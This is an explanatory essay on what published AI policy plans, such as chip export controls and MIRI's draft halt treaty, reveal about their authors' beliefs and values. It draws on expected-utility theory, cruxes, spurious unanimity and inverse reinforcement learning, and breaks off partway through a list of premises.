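# What AI policy recommendations reveal about the beliefs behind them

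## Plans, beliefs, values and cruxes

People who advise governments on artificial intelligence (AI) often back the same policy while expecting very different things of the technology. One such policy is controls on advanced chips, the specialised processors on which companies train and run AI models. In his January 2025 essay *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, urged the US government to keep such chips out of China. He expected that AI smarter than almost all humans at almost all things would require millions of chips and would most likely arrive in 2026 or 2027. He argued that if China got the chips, it might turn parity in AI into military dominance, and that if it did not, the United States and its allies might build a lasting lead.

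Later that year Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, also asked governments to control chips, but their aim was to stop everyone, including Americans, from building superintelligence before anyone knows how to do it safely. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that expects AI to end in catastrophe on its present course. Under their draft treaty, as described in MIRI's *Summary* (2026), the United States and China would move every cluster of chips more powerful than 16 Nvidia H100s (about $500,000 of hardware in 2025) into monitored facilities and ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations. OpenAI used more than ten times that many to train GPT-4, released in 2023.

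These two proposals overlap only in part, since Amodei's controls apply only to China and MIRI's also cover American data centres. Some narrower measures draw support from both camps. The Chip Security Act, a bill before the US Congress, would require advanced chips to verify their location. The House select committee on China backs it as a way to "protect America's AI dominance", a phrase that the Washington Examiner's *Pass the Chip Security Act* quotes with approval. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* lists location verification among the measures that AI safety advocates plan to ask for next. Support for location checks therefore doesn't show whether a person wants to win an AI race or stop it.

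### What a plan contains

A published AI plan is a public document that recommends actions to governments, companies or both, based on what its author thinks powerful AI will do. Some plans are written as treaties and others as essays. One essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), proposes that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democracies agree on limits to the pace of progress, and that democratic governments then try to coordinate with authoritarian ones. Each action a plan recommends is a prescription, or recommendation.

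A few terms recur in nearly all of these documents. Superintelligence is AI that substantially surpasses humans at every cognitive task. A person's timelines are their forecast of when AI will reach a stated level of ability; Amodei's "2026 or 2027" is an example. Alignment difficulty is how hard it is to make a very capable AI reliably pursue what its developers intend. Amodei and MIRI disagree widely about this difficulty. Amodei thinks an extra year or two of work on current models could greatly reduce the risk, while MIRI thinks catastrophe is the most likely result if anyone builds superintelligence with present methods.

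Compute means the processing power used for AI, and also the chips and data centres that supply it. Policy focuses on compute because chips are easier to count than software and because, as MIRI points out, most AI chips depend on one designer (Nvidia), one manufacturer (TSMC) and one maker of the essential machines (ASML). A model's weights are the numbers, often many billions, set by training. Anyone who copies the weights has the model, so many plans also ask for weight security, meaning protection against theft or unauthorised copying.

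### From beliefs and values to advice

On the simplest account of advice, a recommendation comes out of three ingredients. The first is a belief profile, the set of probabilities that a person gives to the factual questions bearing on the plan: when powerful AI will arrive, whether rivals will cooperate, whether smugglers will defeat export controls. A value profile records how good or bad the person holds each outcome to be, including whose welfare counts and how much. A decision rule then combines the two. The standard rule tells the person to choose the action with the highest expected utility:

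EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × u(o)

The expected utility of an action a is the sum, over all possible outcomes o, of each outcome's probability given that action multiplied by its utility. The phrase "given that action" matters a good deal in AI policy. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) objects to the picture of AI development as a throw of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the chance depends on what developers and governments do. The formula allows for this because each action has its own set of probabilities.

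Here is an example with invented numbers. Suppose there are three possible outcomes: AI goes safely with democracies ahead, AI goes safely with an authoritarian rival ahead, or there is a catastrophe. An adviser called Racer assigns these outcomes utilities of 100, 40 and 0, and subtracts 5 for lost trade if the government imposes chip controls. Racer thinks their probabilities would be 70, 20 and 10 percent with controls, and 40, 50 and 10 percent without them. Controls therefore score 0.7 × 100 + 0.2 × 40 + 0.1 × 0 − 5 = 73, compared with 60 for no controls, so Racer recommends controls. The table adds two more advisers. Stopper has Racer's values but a much more pessimistic forecast. Neutral has Racer's forecast but does not care which country leads, and so assigns both safe outcomes 100.

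| Adviser | Chances with controls (%) | Chances without (%) | Score with | Score without | Recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Racer | 70 / 20 / 10 | 40 / 50 / 10 | 73 | 60 | Controls |
| Stopper | 50 / 10 / 40 | 20 / 10 / 70 | 49 | 24 | Controls |
| Neutral | 70 / 20 / 10 | 40 / 50 / 10 | 85 | 90 | Open trade |

Risk attitude, meaning how much expected gain a person would give up to avoid a chance of a very bad outcome, can also change which policy they prefer. Suppose one policy yields a certain 50 points of good, and another yields 60 with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise. The gamble has the higher average, 54. But a cautious person might count each extra point of good for less than the one before, say by taking square roots. The certain 50 then scores about 7.07 and the gamble about 6.97, so the cautious person rejects the gamble while agreeing with everyone else about the odds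 and about which outcomes are better. Economists usually build risk attitude into the utilities, but some other decision rules keep it separate.

It is uncertain how much of the disagreement over AI comes from differing attitudes to risk. *Some "meta-cruxes" for AI x-risk debates*, a post on arguments about existential risk from AI, suggests that many people who urge caution are risk-averse and many who urge speed are risk-seeking. This is an impression from the literature rather than a survey result. Risk attitude also can't explain everyone's position, since a person who shares MIRI's forecast can want a halt without being especially risk-averse.

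### Cruxes

A person's belief is a crux if changing their mind about it would change what they recommend. The term comes from "double crux", a technique for disagreeing productively. The Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning, developed the technique, and *Double crux* (Sabien, 2017) explained it to the public. Two people who disagree about a claim A look for a second claim B that they also disagree about, where each would switch sides on A if they changed their mind about B. In CFAR's example, A is that middle schools should require uniforms, and B is roughly that uniforms soften class distinctions by making it harder for rich and poor pupils to judge one another by their clothes. Once the pair have found B, they agree that the case for uniforms depends on it, and they can look at the evidence.

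Whether a belief is a crux depends on what the person would recommend if they believed something else. Neither the strength of the belief nor its prominence in a document settles that. If Racer came to think that smuggling was widespread, and that controls would raise the chance of a safe democratic lead from 40 percent to only 45, the score for controls would fall to 58, below the 60 for open trade, and Racer would drop them. Whether controls work is therefore a crux for Racer. If Racer instead came to put the chance of catastrophe at 70 percent under either policy, and divided the remaining 30 percent among the other outcomes in the same proportions as before, controls would still score higher, 21 to 20. So Racer could adopt Stopper's highest estimate of catastrophe, the subject on which they differ most, without changing the advice on chips.

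Some recommendations have no single crux. CFAR says a person may have "something like eight co-cruxes of which any five are sufficient", and so could give up several without changing their mind. Other recommendations depend on values as well as beliefs. In *Double Crux*, the CFAR handbook's chapter on the technique, Sabien reasons that two moral, intelligent people who disagree must hold different underlying beliefs, or they would already agree. That is a generous assumption to bring to a conversation, but as a general claim it is false unless "beliefs" includes values. Racer and Neutral share every probability in the table, but no fact about smuggling or Chinese chip factories would change Neutral's mind, because Neutral sees no benefit even in controls that work perfectly.

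Authors occasionally state a crux outright. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) puts one in its title. The February commentary defends the decision to license sales of Nvidia's H200 chip to China, arguing that AI progress had levelled off and that a blockade made sense only if superintelligence was close. It cites Jake Sullivan, the former US national security adviser, and Tal Feldman, who also think that much depends on whether AI accelerates towards superintelligence or reaches a plateau, and who would tighten controls "to the limits of enforceability" if it accelerates. This would be a double crux only if Sullivan and Feldman would relax the controls if AI reached a plateau, and the commentary does not report their advice for that case.

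The Brookings commentary forecast a plateau, but by September Amodei was writing that AI had been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, because AI systems were helping to build their successors. If the plateau was the crux, the recommendation should now change to tighter controls. But the commentary also argues that controls do little to hold back Chinese developers while shutting American firms out of the world's largest chip market. If those reasons are sufficient by themselves, the recommendation stands even if the forecast was wrong.

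### Two directions

The table shows two difficulties in working back from a plan to its author's thinking. Racer and Stopper show that many belief profiles lead to the same recommendation, so a reader cannot infer the forecast from the recommendation. Knowing the forecast is not enough to predict the recommendation either, because Racer and Neutral show that one belief profile leads to many recommendations. Neither result requires specially chosen numbers.

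Real examples of the second kind are hard to find because people who seem to share a forecast often differ on some other question of fact. In *Early US policy priorities for AGI*, a guest post for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Marsh ranks four broad routes to artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that can do most of what people can. An international agreement to slow down ranks first and an unrestrained race between companies ranks last. Most of the group's staff tentatively agree with the post but are divided over export controls, and this division may not be about values. Marsh explains that a stronger American position might persuade a reluctant China to negotiate or might make the United States less interested in a deal, depending on how much each government wants one to begin with.

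Philosophers of science call a related difficulty the underdetermination of theory by data. Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that physicists never test a hypothesis alone. A prediction follows from the hypothesis together with assumptions about instruments and background theory, so a failed prediction shows that at least one of these is false but not which. W. V. Quine extended the argument to all knowledge in 1951, and held that people can keep any statement they like if they revise enough of the others. Similarly, a recommendation follows from beliefs only when they are combined with values and a risk attitude. But a recommendation is a person's advice, and one of the unknowns behind it, the value profile, is not a theory about the world. Unlike nature, the person can also answer questions, but may shade the answers to suit an audience.

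### Why people try anyway

Readers of policy recommendations want to know what the author will support next. Governments read one another's experts for the same reason, and sometimes infer a great deal from what they write. Amodei's 2026 essay on slowing down also asked Washington not to sell powerful chips to China, and Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that China's commerce ministry took the essay as "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The text partly supports this reading, since Amodei wants to preserve the American lead. But he also wants to slow American companies down, which would be surprising if he only wanted hegemony. Someone who had classified his position as "race" in January 2025 would have predicted the chip policy but not the slowdown.

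Knowing an author's cruxes also helps readers avoid pointless arguments. Even strong evidence that AI is more dangerous than Racer thinks would not change Racer's chip policy, but a careful study of smuggling might. Sabien observes that people who argue to win have a reason to hide their cruxes, and may list the one consideration that matters among ten others.

Racer and Stopper can form a coalition to campaign for location checks on chips, but each would like to know when the other will leave it. If China offered a verified mutual halt, Stopper would accept at once, but Racer might not. Published arguments are an unreliable guide to when a partner will leave, because advocates choose them to suit their audience. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, the advocacy arm of a group best known for its warnings about catastrophe, tells readers that the Chip Security Act "Makes America More Competitive".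 The fund may well believe this, but a legislator who backs the bill for that reason has learned very little about what the fund will ask for next.

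## Why one choice fits many combinations of belief and value

Many readers take a call to halt AI as a sign that its author thinks catastrophe likely. A model with only two outcomes shows why this inference fails. Suppose a government can halt the development of more powerful AI or let it go ahead. Going ahead ends in catastrophe with probability p, at a cost of L, and otherwise brings a benefit of B. Halting keeps things as they are and scores zero. The expected utility of going ahead is (1 − p) × B − p × L, and halting is the better choice when this falls below zero, which happens when

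p > B / (B + L)

The threshold on the right depends only on L/B, the ratio of the loss to the benefit. If the two are equal, halting makes sense when the chance of catastrophe is above 50 percent. If the loss is 99 times the benefit, a chance above 1 percent is enough.

Suppose one adviser, Steward, puts the chance of catastrophe at 5 percent but counts the loss of all future generations, so L/B is 30. The threshold is then 1/31, about 3.2 percent, so Steward wants to halt. Another adviser, Mortal, puts the chance at 50 percent but counts only the years of Mortal's own life, with thirty to lose in a catastrophe and sixty to gain from AI-driven medicine. That makes L/B 0.5 and the threshold about 67 percent, so Mortal wants to go ahead despite thinking catastrophe ten times as likely as Steward does.

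Rearranging the rule shows how little a reader learns from the advice. Halting is better when the odds of catastrophe, multiplied by the ratio of loss to benefit, exceed 1:

[p / (1 − p)] × (L / B) > 1

The product is about 1.6 for Steward and 0.5 for Mortal. A reader can infer from a recommendation to halt that the product is above 1, but can't infer either factor, since any probability of catastrophe above zero justifies halting if the ratio of loss to benefit is high enough. If the adviser has also published a forecast, the reader can put a bound on the adviser's values. Someone who gives catastrophe a 5 percent chance and wants to halt must think the loss is more than 19 times as large as the benefit. This bound assumes that the adviser maximises expected utility, and an adviser with a separate aversion to risk might halt at a lower ratio.

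### Opposite reasons for the same policy

Steward and Mortal at least agree that catastrophe would be bad. The French economist and philosopher Philippe Mongin showed that two people can back the same policy while disagreeing about every fact and every value behind it. His example needs only one uncertain event and two outcomes. One person thinks the event will probably happen and prefers the outcome that the policy yields if it does. The other thinks it probably won't happen and prefers the outcome that the policy yields if it doesn't. Each therefore expects the policy to give them what they want. Mongin wrote the example down in 1997 to argue that such agreement gives a government no reason to act (*Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, 2015).

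Suppose two people, Hawk and Dove, are evaluating chip controls that might give one country a lasting monopoly on advanced AI. Hawk wants that monopoly, scores it +1 and its absence −1, and thinks the controls have a 0.8 probability of producing it. Dove fears a monopoly but would welcome controls that only slowed everyone down. Dove therefore scores a monopoly −1 and a slowdown +1, and gives the monopoly a probability of only 0.2. Both score a policy of no controls at 0. The expected utility of controls is 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6 for Hawk and 0.2 × (−1) + 0.8 × 1 = 0.6 for Dove, so they support the controls equally strongly.

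Suppose a careful study then convinces Dove that Hawk was right about the facts. Dove's score becomes 0.8 × (−1) + 0.2 × 1 = −0.6, and Dove starts to campaign against the controls. Settling the factual dispute has ended their agreement on policy. The table shows what happens if they agree on some other forecast.

| Probability of a lasting monopoly that both accept | Hawk's score for controls | Dove's score for controls |
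|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | +0.6 | −0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.2 | −0.6 | +0.6 |

With a shared forecast the two scores always add up to zero, so Hawk and Dove can both want the controls only if they disagree about what the controls will do. A change in Dove's values alone would also end the agreement, because a Dove who wanted a monopoly but still thought it unlikely would score the controls at −0.6. If Dove changed both forecast and values, the score would return to +0.6, and someone who saw only Dove's public position would not notice either change.

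*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) gives an example with higher stakes. Two gentlemen agree to fight a duel to the death, though either could back down. Each scores winning at 1, no duel at 0 and losing at −5, so each will fight only if he puts his own chance of losing below one in six. This is the threshold model again, with B = 1 and L = 5. Both agree to the duel because each is at least 85 percent sure he will win. Their chances of winning can't add up to more than 100 percent, so at least one of them is badly wrong, and if they held similar beliefs there would be no duel.

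Mongin proved that such cases don't depend on carefully balanced numbers, at least within the standard theory of choice under uncertainty, which the statistician Leonard Savage set out in 1954. In Savage's theory, a state of the world is a way that things might stand, whatever the person does, such as "controls would produce a monopoly if anyone imposed them." A consequence is what the person ends up with. An act assigns a consequence to each state, and people rank acts by expected utility. Mongin showed that if two people's probabilities differ at all, and they rank some pair of consequences in opposite order, then there are infinitely many pairs of acts that they rank alike for opposite reasons.

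The proof turns a small disagreement about probabilities into a disagreement about whether an event is more likely than not. Say Hawk gives E only a 30 percent chance and Dove gives it 25 percent. Hawk now opposes the controls, at −0.4, and Dove supports them, at +0.5. Suppose another policy leads to a monopoly if E is true and, if E is false, leaves the outcome to a random draw with a 30 percent chance of a monopoly. Hawk puts the total chance of a monopoly at 0.3 + 0.7 × 0.3 = 51 percent, while Dove puts it at 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.3 = 47.5 percent. Each thinks their preferred outcome is slightly more likely than not, so both support the policy. Savage's axioms guarantee that events can be divided finely enough for this to work however close the two forecasts are.

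No ministry would draft a policy that included a lottery of this kind, so Mongin's result shows that agreement for opposite reasons is common among all conceivable acts, but not how common it is among the few that governments consider. He doesn't claim to have proved the result for every theory of rational choice, but he suspects that similar cases arise in any theory that treats beliefs and desires as independent and covers a wide enough range of acts.

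### What a complete ranking would settle

Savage also proved a theorem that seems to suggest the opposite. If a person ranks every possible act and the ranking satisfies Savage's axioms, only one set of probabilities fits it. The utilities are also fixed, except for the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature in Celsius or Fahrenheit. Given enough choices, an observer could apparently work out a person's beliefs and values exactly.

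We can measure how likely Hawk thinks a monopoly is by offering a choice between two bets. Hawk wins a prize in one if E is true, and the same prize in the other if a ball drawn from an urn of 100 is red. If Hawk prefers the urn when it holds 81 red balls and prefers E when it holds 79, then Hawk's probability for E is about 0.8. Because the prize is the same in both bets, its value doesn't affect which one Hawk prefers. We can measure utilities in a similar way, giving the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If Hawk finds a middle outcome exactly as good as a gamble with a 70 percent chance of the best outcome and a 30 percent chance of the worst, the middle outcome has a utility of 0.7.

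A plan contains far fewer comparisons than this. Marsh's ranking of four routes to AGI, from best to worst, is more informative than most plans, but it gives only three inequalities: the first route beats the second, the second beats the third, and the third beats the fourth. Even if only three outcomes mattered, two probabilities for each route and the utility of the middle outcome would make nine unknowns. A great many combinations of those nine numbers would produce the same ranking.

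Savage's complete ranking also includes acts that nobody could perform. For example, a person must compare a policy that produces safe superintelligence even if alignment is impossible with one that produces catastrophe even if alignment is easy. Later theorists have reduced the number of impossible acts the theorem needs, but they still work from a very large set of preferences, and a policy adviser publishes only a few.

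### When the value of an outcome depends on the state of the world

Even a complete ranking of options does not determine what a person believes, because Savage's uniqueness result also assumes that each consequence is worth the same to that person in every state of the world. That is doubtful for AI policy. A two-year American lead in AI is worth much more, to those who want it, if AI transforms warfare than if AI progress levels off. Economists call this kind of utility state-dependent, and once they allow for it, the same ranking can fit different sets of probabilities.

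Suppose alignment is either hard or easy, and a government is considering a pause. Worrier thinks the two possibilities are equally likely. Optimist gives hard alignment only a 20 percent chance but thinks far more is at stake if it is hard. The table lists the differences in utility between pausing and not pausing.

| Adviser | Chance that alignment is hard | Value of a pause if hard | Chance that alignment is easy | Value of a pause if easy | Expected gain |
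|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worrier | 0.5 | 2 | 0.5 | −1 | 0.5 |
| Optimist | 0.2 | 5 | 0.8 | −0.625 | 0.5 |

The expected gains match because the product of probability and value is the same for both advisers in each state. If alignment is hard, 0.5 × 2 and 0.2 × 5 both equal 1, and if it is easy, 0.5 × (−1) and 0.8 × (−0.625) both equal −0.5. Optimist's values are Worrier's multiplied by 2.5 in the hard state and by 0.625 in the easy one, which exactly offsets the difference in probabilities. If Optimist values everything on this scale, the two will agree about every other policy too, so no choice between policies, real or hypothetical, could distinguish them. For example, if Worrier scores a policy at −4 in the hard state and 3 in the easy one, Optimist scores it at −10 and 1.875, and both expect a loss of 0.5.

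Baccelli (2019), in *The Problem of State-Dependent Utility*, gives the general rule. If p(s) is a person's probability for a state s, and q(s) is any other probability above zero, then

p(s) × u = q(s) × [p(s) / q(s)] × u

An observer can replace each state's probability p with a different probability q, multiply the utilities in that state by p/q, and still fit the same choices. Savage's axioms exclude some kinds of state-dependence. If someone preferred outcome x to outcome y when alignment was hard, and y to x when it was easy, the reversal would show up in their choices and break an axiom. But the axioms don't rule out a difference in overall stakes, where every gap in value between outcomes is larger in one state than in another by the same proportion.

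The statisticians and philosophers Mark Schervish, Teddy Seidenfeld and Joseph Kadane illustrated the difficulty in 1990 with an example about currencies, which Baccelli summarizes. Suppose a person doesn't mind whether a one-dollar prize is paid if some event happens or if it doesn't. An observer concludes that the person thinks the event 50 percent likely. But suppose a euro will be worth one dollar if the event happens and two dollars if it doesn't. The same person would then rather win a euro if the event doesn't happen. An observer who counts in euros, and assumes a euro is always worth the same, would conclude that the person thinks the event only one-third likely. The person's beliefs haven't changed, and neither currency is the only correct one for measuring them.

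Describing outcomes more fully makes the values easier to accept, because "a lead in a world where AI transforms warfare" and "a lead in a world where it doesn't" then count as separate consequences, each with a fixed value. But it also removes the comparisons that Savage's method needs. The method cancels out a prize's value by offering the same prize in both states, and a lead in a world where AI transforms warfare can't come about in a world where it doesn't.

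Decision theorists have looked for other evidence that would separate belief from value. *On State Dependent Preferences and Subjective Probabilities* (Schmeidler, Karni and Vind, 1983) uses preferences under hypothetical probabilities. An observer asks which policy the person would want if the chance of hard alignment were, say, 50 percent, and requires the answers to be consistent with the person's actual preferences. This method distinguishes the two advisers in the table. Told to assume a 20 percent chance of hard alignment, Worrier would oppose the pause (0.2 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = −0.4), while Optimist, who already believes that figure, supports it. But according to *On the determination of subjective probability by choices* (2000), the method depends on an arbitrary choice of hypothetical probabilities and so does not guarantee a unique answer. Edi Karni and David Schmeidler devised a system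 that does. In the version in *An expected utility theory for state-dependent preferences* (2016), the person has a second set of preferences, over lotteries that determine both the state of the world and the prize, such as a 30 percent chance that alignment is hard and AI stops, and a 70 percent chance that it is easy and AI goes ahead. Nobody can run such a lottery, so an observer would have to ask people about it and trust their answers.

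Baccelli shows that choices alone can sometimes identify people's beliefs, but only for people who depart from the standard theory. Some people judge each policy by the most pessimistic of several forecasts they take seriously, a rule economists call maxmin expected utility. They effectively use different probabilities for different policies, so a single rescaling of values may not fit all their choices. Much the same is true of people who can influence which state comes about, as the head of an AI company perhaps can. Both results require further assumptions about how values vary. Baccelli concludes that no amount of choice data will identify the beliefs of an ordinary expected-utility maximiser who can't influence events.

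A reader can sometimes predict what evidence would change an adviser's mind without knowing which combination of belief and value led to the recommendation. Suppose researchers obtain a result that would be three times as likely if alignment were easy as if it were hard. Worrier's probability of hard alignment falls from 50 to 25 percent, and the expected gain from a pause falls to −0.25. Optimist's probability falls from 20 to about 8 percent, and the expected gain falls to about −0.19. Both drop the pause, as they would after any result more than twice as likely under easy alignment. They will change their minds together as long as they agree on how strongly a piece of evidence favours one state over the other. A reader does need to tell Hawk from Dove, because evidence that a monopoly is likely strengthens Hawk's support for chip controls and weakens Dove's.

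### The same problem in machine learning

Computer scientists met the problem when they tried to teach machines by example. In reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a score, called a reward function, and a system learns by trial and error to increase it. The right score for a task such as scrambling an egg is often hard to write down. In 2000 Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell proposed the reverse, which was to watch an expert and infer the reward that the expert's behaviour maximises. They found that many rewards fit the same behaviour. A reward of zero for everything fits any behaviour, since no other behaviour would score better. They suggested picking the reward under which the observed behaviour beats the alternatives by the widest margin, but this rule gives no evidence about which reward is true.

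Economists had worked on much the same task since the 1980s, and Rawat and Rust (2026) report in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that both fields still face the problem that several reward functions can explain the same behaviour. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) explains that even unlimited observations of an expert are consistent with a whole family of reward functions, because an observer can add a bonus for reaching any situation and subtract it when the expert moves on.

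The methods can still be useful. Rawat and Rust describe how Google Maps used 110 million trips to infer which routes travellers preferred, and improved the quality of its recommendations by 16 to 24 percent. But those travellers repeatedly made similar choices on roads whose lengths and speeds Google already knew, whereas an adviser on superintelligence makes a few recommendations about a situation that has never arisen.

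Beliefs are as hard to recover as goals. Bellot, Richens and Everitt (2025), in *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour*, imagine an AI that prescribes one of two treatments and has learned exactly how each works on ordinary patients. Observers want to know which it would choose for patients who also take a drug that holds their blood pressure at a fixed level. Two sets of beliefs about cause and effect fit everything the AI has done so far but favour different treatments. Before watching the AI, the observers know only that its estimate of one treatment's advantage over the other lies between −1 and 1. Its behaviour narrows this to between −0.4 and 0.8, but the range still includes zero, so they can't tell which treatment the AI would prefer. In other cases, observers can rule out some decisions.

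All these methods assume that the person or machine is at least roughly rational. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) drop that assumption in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*. They describe a person as a reward function and a "planner", which turns the reward into action and contains all the person's biases and mistakes. If the planner can be anything, any reward fits any behaviour. For example, someone who keeps losing at chess may be a bad player who wants to win or a good player who wants to lose.

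Armstrong and Mindermann find that applying Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest explanation, to this problem gives the wrong results. They measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that would produce a given pair of planner and reward. Reversing both the goals and the reasoning in a sensible account of a person gives an account in which the person wants the opposite of what they seem to want and works against it at every step. This account predicts exactly the same behaviour, and its program needs only a couple of extra minus signs. Some absurd accounts are simpler still, such as one in which the person has no goals and just does whatever they do.

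The argument has limits. The length of a program depends on the programming language, and one could invent a language in which the sensible account is the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue only informally that sensible accounts are more complicated than absurd ones, and they label that part of the case a conjecture. They establish more firmly that, in any reasonable language, simplicity can't separate a sensible account from its mirror image. People still judge one another's goals all the time, and often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as reasonable thinking, and that people did not learn these assumptions from observing behaviour alone.

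### Whether charity or simplicity helps

Readers of AI plans share those assumptions, so perhaps they can rule out the strange interpretations and keep the sensible one. Philosophers call the practice of interpreting people as mostly reasonable the principle of charity. It easily rules out the mirror image, since nobody seriously thinks that MIRI wants a catastrophe and has failed at every attempt to cause one.

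Reading charitably is much less help in telling apart the advisers in this section, because none of them is unreasonable. Mongin says his argument doesn't rely on anyone being irrational, and Hawk and Dove can each defend the controls coherently. A more demanding kind of charity assumes both that an author's logic is sound and that their probabilities match the evidence. That would help if the evidence pointed to one forecast, but well-informed people disagree widely about how difficult alignment is. A charitable reader of a call to halt could conclude that its author sees a 5 percent chance of catastrophe and cares greatly about future generations, or sees a 60 percent chance and cares mainly about people now alive.

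The case for simplicity is stronger in the dispute over state-dependent utility. Savage's theorem does not rule out other formulas that might match a person's psychology better, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* favour the standard expected-utility reading as the best explanation of the person's preferences. If a fixed set of values explains all of someone's choices, it seems needlessly complicated to add values that change from state to state.

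The simpler account may not be true of the person. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* distinguishes accounts that differ only in notation from those that describe different minds. Multiplying all of someone's probabilities by ten changes only the notation, like measuring a table in inches instead of metres. Shifting value between states, or replacing a belief with an attitude to risk, describes a different mind even when the person's choices stay the same. On this view, Optimist really is more hopeful than Worrier about alignment. If both rank every policy alike, a reader who preferred the simplest account would describe at least one of them wrongly.

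Simplicity also helps a reader choose only between kinds of explanation, and most of the uncertainty about a plan is over numbers. Steward's 5 percent is no more complicated than Mortal's 50, and Hawk's probabilities and values are Dove's with the labels swapped. To choose between them, a reader has to know something about the author besides the recommendation. Otherwise, charitable readers are likely to assume the author shares their own opinions, since they find those most reasonable.

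## The different arguments for compute governance and weight security

Most people who publish an AI plan also argue for it, and a reader can learn more from the argument than from the recommendation alone. For example, Amodei's case for chip controls depends on the premise that a Chinese lead in AI would be harmful, while MIRI's does not. Writing each argument as numbered premises makes such differences easy to see. These lists are reconstructions, and an author might word a premise differently or have other reasons in private.

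### US chip controls in late 2026

In a 2024 study of compute governance, Girish Sastry, Lennart Heim and colleagues distinguished three ways governments can use control over compute. They can gain visibility into who uses large amounts of it and for what. They can change its allocation, for example by barring exports to one country or subsidising chips for universities. And they can use it for enforcement, for example by cutting off a company that breaks safety rules.

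American policy has mostly been about allocation. The Commerce Department has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and on 19 November 2026 it extended the restrictions to chips that Chinese companies rent in other countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an exporter now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies headquartered in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance", which combines a chip's speed with the length of the numbers it works on. That is about 760 Nvidia H100s. The rule also requires licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, where the department thinks the risk of smuggling is too high.

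The same rule formally repealed most of the January 2025 AI Diffusion Rule, including its export classification for model weights. The government had already announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the Diffusion Rule. So on a single day, the United States tightened its chip controls and removed a control on weights. Many AI plans recommend both policies, but a government can easily adopt one without the other.

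Congress may go further. The Korea Times' *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction* (2026) describes four bills that gained support in November, after allegations that Megaspeed, an Nvidia partner, had helped China obtain restricted chips. One is the Chip Security Act. Of the others, the AI Overwatch Act would give Congress more power over chip exports, the Match Act would press US allies to restrict chipmaking equipment, and the Remote Access Security Act would help the Commerce Department stop Chinese firms from renting chips abroad. Republicans want to attach new restrictions to the annual defence bill, which Congress has to pass. China Money Network's *China Chip Controls Put Nvidia Leadership and U.S. Policy Under Congressional Scrutiny* (2026) reports that the Senate Banking Committee also planned to question Commerce officials in early December.

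Officials defend the new rule on grounds of national security. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, says it wants to stop companies from getting round existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. BIS (2026) announced the rule under a headline about "American Super Intelligence Technology". EconoTimes' *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (2026) lists the uses that worry the bureau: military programmes, cyber operations, weapons development and disinformation. The list does not include losing control of AI, though someone who feared that might also welcome the rule.

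### Keeping a lead

The best-known case for export controls is that they help the United States stay ahead. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that the country which first built superintelligence could gain a decisive military advantage. Amodei wrote later that year that democracies should scale up AI quickly while blocking their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment. Scher and colleagues put both authors in the same category, as people who want to "race ahead while slowing opponents". Amodei's argument of January 2025 goes roughly as follows:

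1. For the next few years, the most capable AI will need millions of advanced chips.
2. China cannot make that many itself, and export controls can stop it from buying or smuggling them.
3. A country with a clear lead in AI may be able to turn it into lasting military dominance.
4. It would be much worse for China to dominate than for the United States and its allies to do so.
5. The United States should therefore keep advanced chips out of China.

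None of the premises in this list concerns the risk that AI escapes human control. Amodei takes that risk seriously, but someone who thought it was zero could accept them all.

A lead can also be useful for safety. The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, proposes in a set of recommendations on the automation of AI research that the government close gaps in its chip controls and tighten those on chipmaking equipment. IFP gives the purpose as "more time and leverage" to manage the risks of such automation. That suggests a different argument:

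1. AI systems that do AI research will create risks that take time to manage.
2. American developers can afford to take that time only if their rivals are well behind.
3. Tighter controls will keep rivals further behind.
4. The developers, or the government, will actually spend the extra time on safety.
5. The United States should therefore tighten its controls.

If American companies used a longer lead to go faster, that would undermine the argument that a lead gives time for safety, but not the argument from military dominance. Aschenbrenner used both arguments, since he thought a healthy lead would give the United States room to get safety right. The present lead leaves little room for that. EconoTimes reports that a group of senators urging the Commerce Department to tighten controls cited estimates that China is six to nine months behind. Scher and colleagues thought in 2025 that if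 the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

### Verifying a halt

MIRI's reason for wanting a halt appears in the first lines of *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Its signatories would declare themselves "alarmed by the prospect" that superintelligence would kill everyone. The longer case that Scher and colleagues make can be written with a weaker first premise:

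1. If companies go on as they are, there is at least a 10 percent chance that superintelligence will cause human extinction.
2. No government should accept a risk that large.
3. A halt works only if it covers every country that could build superintelligence.
4. Countries that distrust each other will halt only if they can verify that the others have halted too.
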